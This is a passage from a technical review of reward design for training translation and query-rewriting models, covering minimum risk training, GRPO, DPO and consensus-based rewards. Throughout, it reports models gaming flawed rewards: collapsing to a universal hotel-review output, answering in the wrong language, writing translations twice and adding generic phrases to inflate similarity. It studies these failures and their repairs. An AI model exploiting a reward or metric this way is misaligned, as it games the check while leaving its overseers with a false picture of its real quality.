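Training raised BLEURT by 15% and BARTScore by 92%, even though the outputs collapsed. BERTScore caused no collapse with the same loss and the same way of generating candidates, but it rose by only 0.7%, so there may have been little to gain from optimising it. The COMET result is harder to judge because some of the lost BLEU may reflect good paraphrases, and there was no human evaluation to separate these from errors.

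The same metric could be safe in one language and unsafe in another. The next table shows the effect of training on BLEURT in all six directions and the number of updates at which BLEURT peaked.

| Direction | Change in BLEURT | Change in BLEU | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | 1,400 |
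| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | 100 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | 250 |

The severe failures all occurred when translating out of English, and after far more updates, because the rule for choosing a checkpoint let training continue for as long as BLEURT rose. A fixed limit of a few hundred updates would have hidden the problem in at least some of these runs. BARTScore caused a collapse in every direction except Finnish–English, where BLEU fell by 7.9%.

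### Proposed causes and repairs

Yan and colleagues propose that a universal translation must be easy for the translation model to produce and must be rated highly by the metric. The English–German training data contained many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable," which made reviews easy to produce. BLEURT's training data, which came partly from translation datasets and included a large amount of synthetic text, may have had the same bias.

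The hotel reviews explain the form of the German outputs better than they explain BLEURT's weakness, since BLEURT also failed on English–Chinese, where the translation data came from a different collection. Retraining BLEURT without the suspect texts and repeating the experiment would test their role directly.

Yan and colleagues argue that BARTScore can rate bad outputs highly because it is based on a model's probabilities, and such metrics tend to reward text that is easy to generate, such as a repeated word. When they instead scored the probability of the reference given the output, the model learned universal suffixes, which it could add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

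Their first repair mixes the minimum risk loss with the ordinary loss on correct translations, as Edunov and colleagues had done. With BLEURT as the reward on English–German, the best weights on the minimum risk loss were 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on the ordinary loss. BLEU and BERTScore then stayed about level while the learned metrics rose. BLEURT still gives the hotel review a high score, but the ordinary loss now penalises the model heavily for producing it. The ordinary loss also limits the drift in total probability, so we cannot tell from the repair's success whether a flawed score or a weakness in the minimum risk loss caused the original failure.

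The second repair changes the score by combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, so a bad text must score well on both metrics to be rewarded. Both combinations prevented the collapse, and the one with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

Yan and colleagues checked for repeated outputs by computing the entropy of the 3,003 test translations, a measure of their variety. If every output is different, the entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55 bits. The reference translations and both combinations reached this value, while BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common outputs. The combinations therefore stopped the repetition, but entropy does not measure translation quality, and two metrics can share a flaw.

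### Translation metrics in recent reinforcement learning

Similar failures have appeared with much larger models and newer training methods. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, using GRPO with the reference-free version of MetricX as the reward. They used both GRPO's limit on update size and its penalty for moving away from the original model.

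When trained on this reward alone, the model answered in the wrong language 92.4% of the time. MetricX gave high scores to good translations into any language, so it did not penalise Korean output when the task was to translate into Chinese. The table shows the effect of adding two checks. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU, and the xCOMET metric used here gives any output in the wrong language the worst possible score. Both scores are averaged over translations from seven languages into many others.

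| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check gives the minimum reward to any output in the wrong language. Word alignment matches source words to output words by their embeddings and penalises missing and added content. Without word alignment, xCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by three, and the outputs were longer than the references, which averaged 62 tokens. An evaluation with neural metrics alone would have missed this remaining fault.

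With both checks in place, human raters preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred the trained model's translations in 51% of cases and called 39% ties. Training therefore improved translation quality, at least for these two language pairs.

In preliminary experiments, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues believe that it treated the second copy as the reference and gave the translation a high score for matching it. The larger models did not repeat their translations.

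In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that when they trained only on COMET-type metrics, the reward stayed high but BLEU fell rapidly. The model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they added BLEU to the reward, both scores rose in models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. However, those models had first learned from worked examples, so the reward was not the only difference. A caption in the paper also describes translation quality as improving under every reward, which conflicts with the main text.

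Similarity rewards outside translation have failed in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques that matched those written by people. When the reward measured only how many human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A score that also penalised unmatched points worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical critiques. The similarity reward kept rising while the reward for correct final judgements fell. To fix this, the scorer was made to check for repetition first.

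A similarity reward can work, especially when its designers anticipate the easiest ways to exploit it. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) used the cosine between text embeddings as a GRPO reward for explanations of medical-school admission material, and describes it as a practical and effective alternative to word overlap and language-model judges. A cosine reward also improved translations in Wieting and colleagues' experiments.

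Some papers suggest the optimiser may be at fault. *R1-T1* (2025), which trains a reasoning model for translation with COMET, warns that a continuous reward may destabilise gradient updates and slow convergence. *DeepTrans* (2025) instead considers COMET poorly calibrated as a training goal and notes its weakness on literary text. A better optimiser could address the concern in *R1-T1* but not those in *DeepTrans*.

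### How similarity can rise while rank does not

In search, even a perfectly accurate similarity score can be the wrong reward because it ignores the competing passages. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite queries for image search and found a large gap between similarity and rank.

One image search engine used CLIP, a model that places texts and images in the same embedding space. The queries were Chinese captions, which CLIP handles poorly, so a model trained with GRPO rewrote them to retrieve the matching photograph. When the reward was the cosine similarity between the rewrite and the target image, the average similarity rose throughout training, but the share of queries whose target ranked first fell sharply.

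In its rewrites, the model had begun to add phrases that fit almost any photograph, such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood". These phrases brought the query closer to the target and to most of its competitors. Zhang and colleagues call this score inflation.

They explain it by splitting each image's embedding $z$ into the average embedding of the collection, $\mu$, and the part specific to that image, $\tilde{z}$. The similarity of a query $q$ to the image is then

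$$q \cdot z = q \cdot \mu + q \cdot \tilde{z}$$

The first term is the same for every image. When the search engine compares the target $z^{+}$ with a competitor $z^{-}$, this term cancels:

$$q \cdot z^{+} - q \cdot z^{-} = q \cdot (\tilde{z}^{+} - \tilde{z}^{-})$$

A similarity reward pays the model for raising $q \cdot \mu$, although doing so cannot improve the rank.

The same arithmetic applies to passages. Suppose a collection has a gold passage on the flag of Ecuador and a competing passage on the flag of Colombia. Each embedding has three components, for striped flags in general, for Ecuador and for Colombia. The gold passage is (0.96, 0.28, 0) and the Colombia passage is (0.96, 0, 0.28). A specific query that names Ecuador is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A vague query about yellow, blue and red stripes is (0.98, 0.12, 0.16), with a slightly larger component for Colombia than for Ecuador.

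| Query | Similarity to the gold passage | Similarity to the competitor | Rank of the gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.58 + 0.22 = 0.80 | 0.58 + 0 = 0.58 | 1 |
| Vague | 0.94 + 0.03 = 0.97 | 0.94 + 0.04 = 0.99 | 2 |

The first number in each sum comes from the general component and the second from the component for one country. Replacing the specific query with the vague one raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.97 but moves the gold passage from first to second place.

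The cancellation shows why a higher similarity need not help. It can also do harm, partly because cosine similarity scales the query vector to length one, so a larger general component leaves less room for the details that distinguish one passage from another. In the example, the right passage goes from scoring 0.22 higher than the wrong one to scoring about 0.01 lower.

GRPO's baseline does not remove the general term, because a vague rewrite still scores above its group's average. Subtracting each rewrite's average similarity to the whole collection would remove it and would take one extra dot product. That would discourage phrases that fit everything, but not phrases that fit a few close competitors. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the target's rank instead, and recall then improved steadily.

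They also mention a problem with the optimiser. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies noise when the rewrites have nearly the same score, and rescaling could have done the same in IterCQR. But noise alone would not explain why similarity rose throughout training or why generic phrases spread. Both suggest that the reward was the main problem.

The GRAPE experiment only partly resembles IterCQR. IterCQR's narrow range of high cosines could be explained by a large component shared by most query and passage embeddings, and its outputs also drifted towards a general style. But its decline was mainly in keyword search, whereas in the GRAPE experiment retrieval got much worse with the same encoder used to compute the reward. GRAPE also searched for images rather than passages and used GRPO rather than minimum risk training. It therefore demonstrates a danger of similarity rewards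 but does not establish that the same thing happened in IterCQR.

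## Training on selected outputs, preference pairs and rankings instead

A bad score has to be replaced, but the other suspected causes of instability come from how minimum risk training uses the score. The model that generates the candidates keeps changing, the size of each update depends on the scale of the rewards, and the candidates' total probability can drift. The main alternatives use less of the information in the score. If three candidates have cosines of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 with the gold passage, for example, training can use only the best candidate, which of two candidates scored higher, or the order of all three.

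| Method | What it uses | Does the loss rise if all three become equally less probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | All three values | No |
| Training on the best output | The third is best | Yes |
| Preference pair | The third is better than the first | No |
| Ranking loss | The order of all three | No |

The last three methods ignore the scale of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.2. They are only as good as the ranking the scores produce, and they still need candidates to choose from.

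### Training on the best output

Finkelstein and colleagues introduced MBR finetuning, which moves the computation for MBR decoding from inference to training. A teacher model translates a set of sentences with MBR decoding, and a student model learns to reproduce those translations with the ordinary training loss. The student then translates new sentences with beam search. The teacher can be a stronger model or the student itself before finetuning, and neither option requires human translations.

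Their English–German student had 375 million parameters, and BLEURT was the utility. The table gives scores on the 2020 version of COMET. All the models used beam search except the one in the second row.

| Training data | Sentences | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8 |
| None, but with MBR decoding | – | 59.4 |
| The model's own beam search outputs | 30,426 | 57.1 |
| The model's own MBR outputs | 30,426 | 58.0 |
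| Human translations | 30,426 | 61.0 |
| The model's own MBR outputs | 200,000 | 59.9 |
| MBR outputs from PaLM 2, a large Google model | 200,000 | 63.5 |

With the smaller dataset, the gain of 0.2 points was not statistically significant, and MetricX scores fell slightly. That dataset's sentences came from news tests, and COMET scores improved on news but fell on conversations. With 200,000 sentences from the web, MetricX scores improved, and COMET scores improved on all four kinds of text in the test set.

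The stronger teacher, PaLM 2, helped most, partly because of MBR selection. Students already trained on human translations scored 61.6 after training on PaLM 2's greedy outputs and 63.6 after training on its MBR outputs. Professional translators rated several of the systems, but not those trained on MBR outputs, so the evidence for MBR finetuning comes entirely from automatic metrics.

This method removes all three sources of instability within a training run. The teacher is fixed, the size of the winning margin has no effect, and the ordinary loss rises whenever the chosen text becomes less probable.

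The metric's errors remain, however. When the student trained on 30,426 MBR outputs used MBR decoding with BLEURT again, its COMET score fell from 58.0 to 55.2, below that of the model without this training. Selecting its outputs by quality estimation instead raised the score to 60.0. Finkelstein and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting to the metric used for selection. Scoring the candidates also still takes a lot of computation.

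### Learning from the best and the worst

Training on the best output provides no examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs, each with a better output $y^+$ and a worse output $y^-$ for the same input. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta d), \qquad d = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

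Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $d$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the better output since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off as $d$ grows.

The gradient pushes the log-probability of the better output up and that of the worse output down, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight is 0.05 at the start and falls to 0.012 when $d$ reaches 20, so pairs that the model has already learned have little further effect.

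DPO does not prevent drift, because $d$ depends only on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities. Suppose the better output's log-probability falls from −20 to −25 and the worse one's falls from −22 to −32. Then $d$ rises from 0 to 5 and the loss decreases, although the better output has become about 148 times less probable. The frozen copy doesn't prevent this, since it only supplies the starting values. Adding the ordinary loss on the better output would penalise this change.

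In 2024, Guangyu Yang and colleagues used MBR decoding to choose preference pairs for translation. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, extended the method to general instructions and repeated it over several rounds. Their utility was Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, which scores a candidate from 1 to 5, given the instruction and a pseudo-reference.

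Training began with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already been trained on 3,000 example conversations. Each round used 3,000 new prompts and 12 candidates per prompt from the latest model. The candidates with the highest and lowest average scores formed the preference pair. Comparing every candidate with the 11 others takes 132 judge calls per prompt, or 396,000 per round.

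The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o judged both.

| Training and decoding | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy search | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model, MBR decoding | 10.0% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| DPO, one round, greedy search | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.78 | 6.48 |
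| DPO, two rounds, greedy search | 7.2% | 13.9% | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| DPO, three rounds, greedy search | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| Best output only, three rounds, greedy search | 6.5% | – | 5.51 | – |

After three rounds, the larger model with greedy search did better than its starting version with MBR decoding. The smaller model did so only on MT-Bench. Training on the best output alone gave much smaller gains, so the rejected outputs contributed a lot. Improvements were larger for writing than for mathematics and coding, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a training set of mostly writing prompts.

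Neither model became worse in any round. The candidates change only between rounds, so each round has a fixed target. But some of the improvement may come from what the judge learned in its own training rather than from agreement among the candidates.

Cosine similarity between embeddings was a poor utility for these tasks. In decoding tests on five Llama models with 30 candidates, the judge raised the average AlpacaEval win rate by 3.6 points over greedy search and BERTScore raised it by 1.5, while cosine similarity lowered it by 1.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that embeddings capture broad differences between texts but not the finer ones between similar answers. Cosine similarity also tended to select longer answers.

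### Semantic voting

Cosine similarity has worked better for choosing pairs in translation and summarisation. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses per input and embeds them with SimCSE, a small sentence encoder. It then clusters the responses by similarity and discards all but the largest cluster as outliers. Within that cluster, the responses with the highest and lowest mean cosine similarity to the others form a pair for DPO.

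They compared this with two other ways of choosing pairs without human labels. In self-judging, the model rates its own responses on a five-point scale. In entropy minimisation, the preferred responses are those the model is most certain about. All three methods used DPO. The table gives BLEU, averaged over translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish.

| Model | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
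|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting was the only method without a severe failure, though it was not always the best. After training with entropy minimisation, Llama 8B scored zero on German. Self-judging cut the same model's ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, from 20.7 to 0.1 on news summaries. Semantic voting lowered only one of 66 scores across the translation and summarisation tests, by 0.1 points. It also built its preference pairs in 0.1% to 5% of the time the other methods took.

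The gains might be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the models trained on the test inputs, though without the reference answers. On other translation tests, average BLEU still rose, from 18.6 to 20.9 for Qwen 1.5B and from 7.3 to 8.2 for Llama 1B, although Llama's French score fell. Second, the very low starting scores may partly reflect formatting, because the models had to put their answers in a special box. Using badly formatted answers as the rejected outputs raised Llama 1B's average to 6.9, compared with 5.1 for standard semantic voting, but lowered Qwen 1.5B's.

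A control experiment shows that the similarity score carries information about quality. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the better and worse outputs in every pair, training made the models worse in nearly all cases. By contrast, in the REINFORCE experiment of Choshen and colleagues, a constant reward worked as well as BLEU.

The information is weak, though. For the two largest models, Jiang and colleagues compared the order of the candidates with MetricX's order and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.10 and 0.24. Leaving ties aside, this means the two orders agreed on only 55% to 62% of pairs of translations. DPO avoids many of the closest and least reliable comparisons here because it uses only the candidates at the two extremes.

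A method that uses every score has to rely on those comparisons too. When Jiang and colleagues used the mean cosine as a GRPO reward, average performance was competitive with two other unsupervised rewards, but results varied noticeably between runs. Results were much steadier with a reward based on the size of each response's cluster, which gives all members of a cluster the same reward. They suggested that the continuous scores produced many wrong preferences. To test this, they replaced the scores with five levels, from 1 for the lowest fifth to 5 for the highest. Results then varied much less between runs.

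This is more direct evidence about instability than the IterCQR ablation, because it compares repeated runs. It supports the idea that a finely graded similarity reward can destabilise training, at least when the references are the model's own samples. Using five levels also limits the effect of outliers, which could explain part of the improvement. If four responses score about 0.9 and one scores 0.3, GRPO's normalisation gives the outlier an advantage of −2.0, compared with −1.4 if the five responses get the levels 1 to 5. Testing a reward based on the full order of the candidates would separate the two explanations, because it would limit outliers without merging close scores.

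### AdaCQR's ranking loss

Preference pairs discard every candidate between the best and the worst. AdaCQR uses the order of all 32 of its candidates. For a candidate that puts the gold passage at rank $r_s$ in keyword search and $r_d$ in dense search, its fusion metric is

$$M = \frac{1}{r_s} + \frac{1}{r_d}$$

Lai and colleagues designed this metric to find rewrites that work well in both kinds of search, but it can favour a rewrite that works well in only one. A rewrite that puts the gold passage first in keyword search and 100th in dense search scores 1.01, while one that puts it second in both searches scores 1.00.

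With the candidates sorted from best ($C_1$) to worst ($C_n$), the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; f(C_j) - f(C_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the model's length-adjusted log-probability for a candidate. The loss requires each candidate to lead the next by at least $\lambda$, the one after that by $2\lambda$, and so on. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and three candidates have $f$ values of −1.0, −0.9 and −1.2, in order of quality. The first should lead the second by 0.1 but trails it by 0.1, so this pair adds 0.2 to the loss. The other two pairs already have the required gaps and add nothing. Training therefore pushes the first candidate up and the second down, and leaves the third alone.

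Once all the gaps are large enough, this loss and its gradient are zero, whereas minimum risk training continues to favour the best candidate until it has nearly all the weight. With this loss, rescaling can no longer magnify small differences in similarity, and generating the candidates only once keeps the target fixed. Drift is still possible, so AdaCQR adds the ordinary loss.

The required gaps depend only on the candidates' positions in the list. The best of 32 candidates must lead the worst by $31\lambda$, whether the worst ranks the gold passage third or 300th. Lai and colleagues also list the extra retrieval time and storage among the method's limitations.

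### Rewards based on the gold passage's rank

The fusion metric changes both the score and the loss, because it measures where the gold passage ranks in the search results. Other systems combine this kind of score with preference pairs or GRPO.

*Ask Optimal Questions* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces RetPO, in which GPT-4 first writes many versions of each question. Some only add missing context, some focus on a particular aspect of the question, and some include a guess at the answer. The resulting dataset has 410,000 rewrites from 12,000 conversations and records the rank that a search engine gave the gold passage for each rewrite. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first learns to reproduce up to five of the best rewrites per question, then trains with DPO on pairs of rewrites for which the gold passage ranked differently.

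In keyword search on TopiOCQA, GPT-4's rewrites had an MRR of 18.5, and a Llama model that imitated GPT-4 reached 19.0. Training on the best-ranked rewrites gave 23.4, and adding DPO raised this to 28.3. Guessed answers were an important part of the gain, since the score was only 22.0 without them. They also explain why RetPO scored 32.0 on the first question of each conversation, where there is no earlier context to add, while the imitating model scored 17.9.

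RetPO's training data is fixed, and the scale of the search scores does not matter. Its DPO stage can still drift, because the earlier training on good rewrites only improves the starting point and adds nothing to the DPO loss. The method also needs gold passages and a much larger model to write the candidates.

In *Aligned Query Expansion*, Yang, Penha and colleagues (2025) avoided the larger model. For each question, their three-billion-parameter model wrote 50 expansions, which are short texts to add to the query. They ranked the expansions by how high the correct document came in a keyword search using each one. They then compared training on the best expansion, DPO on the best and worst, and the first method followed by the second. They also tested filtering, which generates 50 expansions for every search and uses a separate model trained to pick the best one.

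The table shows how often the top result was correct. For TriviaQA, the models trained on other TriviaQA questions. For the other three datasets, they trained on Natural Questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 22.1% | 46.3% | 18.9% | 44.2% |
| Expansion without training | 23.5% | 46.3% | 25.9% | 44.1% |
| Filtering | 28.5% | 42.6% | 9.1% | 23.7% |
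| Best expansion only | 25.2% | 47.6% | 28.0% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 29.8% | 50.2% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Best expansion, then DPO | 30.8% | 49.8% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

DPO added more than training on the best expansion did in three of the four columns. On EntityQuestions, a dataset unlike the training data, DPO alone scored slightly below the original question, and training on the best expansions first prevented this. With TriviaQA as the training data, however, DPO alone scored higher on EntityQuestions than the combination did, at 47.0% against 45.1%. The results therefore do not consistently support a stabilising effect from the first stage.

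Filtering did badly on new datasets, which shows the risk of relying on a learned scorer outside its training data. The trained models need no scorer after training, and on TriviaQA they used about 70% less time and memory than filtering.

The image search system GRAPE keeps online training. It generates new rewrites with the current model throughout, and Zhang and colleagues replace the similarity reward with one based on the rank $r$ of the target among $N$ images:

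$$R = 1 - \frac{2(r-1)}{N-1}$$

The reward runs from 1 for first place to −1 for last. A second reward gives 1 for a correctly formatted output and −1 otherwise. GRAPE put the target in the top ten more often than rewrites from the same language model without this training. The average gain over five datasets was 4.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP.

This reward removes the incentive for the score inflation described earlier. GRAPE also penalizes moving away from the original model, which limits drift. The candidates still change as the model does, and the search engine must rank the images for every correctly formatted rewrite, but ranking takes little compute when the image embeddings are stored.

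The distances between ranks still matter after GRPO's normalisation, although Zhang and colleagues write that it leaves only the relative order of the rewrites to guide training. If three rewrites put the target at ranks 1, 2 and 500, their normalised linear rewards are 0.709, 0.705 and −1.414, so training hardly distinguishes first place from second. Reciprocal ranks would give 1.23, 0.00 and −1.22. So the linear reward mainly teaches the model to avoid very bad rewrites, whereas MRR depends mostly on the top few places.

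Normalisation still magnifies small differences when the rewards are based on ranks. Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 give normalised rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as ranks of 1, 300 and 599. The advantage over similarity is that a difference in rank at least reflects a real difference in the search results.

### Repeated training on a model's own consensus

A gold reference passage stays the same throughout training. But when the reward is agreement with the model's own samples, each update changes the references as well as the candidates, and the model can increase its reward simply by producing less varied samples.

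For embeddings of length one, this follows from the mean-vector identity. If $m$ is the mean embedding of the model's outputs for an input, the expected cosine between two independent samples is $\lVert m \rVert^2$. The mean squared distance of the outputs from $m$ is $1 - \lVert m \rVert^2$, so raising the average agreement reduces the spread by the same amount. A model gets the highest possible reward when all its outputs for an input have the same embedding, whether they are right or wrong.

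Jiang and colleagues measured the spread of Qwen 7B's outputs before and after one application of semantic voting. The root mean square deviation of the embeddings fell by 11% to 21%, depending on the dataset, while the variety of words barely changed. They connect this to model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs produces an increasingly narrow range of text. They think this is unlikely to be a serious problem in practice because few people train models this way for several rounds, and because a higher sampling temperature can restore variety. But Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of training on MBR-selected pairs, and raising the temperature provides no information about which of the lost answers were correct.

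Majority voting has a similar weakness. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the most common one and 0 otherwise, and a model is trained on ten questions. On seven of them, it initially gives the right answer 60% of the time. On each of the other three, it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes every majority unanimous, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model never again gives the right answer to the last three questions.

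In this example, training can only raise the model's accuracy to the level majority voting had before training. A real model might do better if what it learns on easy questions helps with hard ones, or worse if mistakes spread in the same way. Jiang and colleagues describe majority voting as effective in several earlier training methods, including one that uses the votes as GRPO rewards. They also tested a similar reward, for belonging to a large cluster, and got steady results across runs. This does not rule out collapse, because every run could settle on the same wrong answers.

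Repeated rounds of training have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores levelled off by the third round but did not fall. Finkelstein and colleagues trained on translations chosen by quality estimation, and a second round lowered COMET from 59.6 to 58.1, only slightly above the untrained model's 57.8. The difference may be because Finkelstein and colleagues reused the same sentences in both rounds, while Wu and colleagues used new prompts each time. Neither study tested pure consensus, since Wu and colleagues used an outside judge and Finkelstein and colleagues used a metric that scores each candidate without comparing it to the others.

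A study from Tohoku University comes closer, because the model in training also supplies the embeddings. In *自己生成・自己選好データを活用した事後学習の効果検証* (a test of post-training on data that a model generates and selects itself), 吉田, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two small models write 50 new answers to each prompt in their training data. The researchers then added the original answer and ranked all 51 by mean cosine similarity.

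As a safeguard, the method uses the original answer as the preferred one when it ranks low, because a low rank may mean that most of the new answers have converged on a mistake. The table shows average benchmark scores for different cut-offs. Before this training, llm-jp-3 (980 million parameters) scored 19.51 and SmolLM3 (three billion) scored 65.79.

| When the original answer is preferred | llm-jp-3, best answer only | llm-jp-3, DPO | SmolLM3, best answer only | SmolLM3, DPO |
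|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless it ranks first | 19.83 | 16.05 | 65.29 | 66.06 |
| If it ranks in the bottom 30% | 20.15 | 18.85 | 65.93 | 67.17 |
| If it ranks in the bottom 50% | 19.52 | 18.85 | 65.57 | 65.59 |
| If it ranks in the bottom 70% | 19.25 | 19.21 | 66.05 | 67.72 |
| Always | 19.02 | 18.78 | 65.36 | 67.27 |

With DPO and no safeguard, llm-jp-3 lost 3.5 points in a single round, and its reading comprehension score fell from 34.4 to 20.5. Keeping the original answer when it ranked in the bottom 30% prevented most of the damage. SmolLM3 improved slightly even without this safeguard, so training on consensus is not always harmful.

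吉田 and colleagues conclude that mixing original and self-selected answers works best. But for SmolLM3 with DPO, always preferring the original answer scored 67.27, close to the best result of 67.72. Most of the gain therefore did not require the model to choose its own preferred answers. Consensus was still useful for picking the answers to reject.
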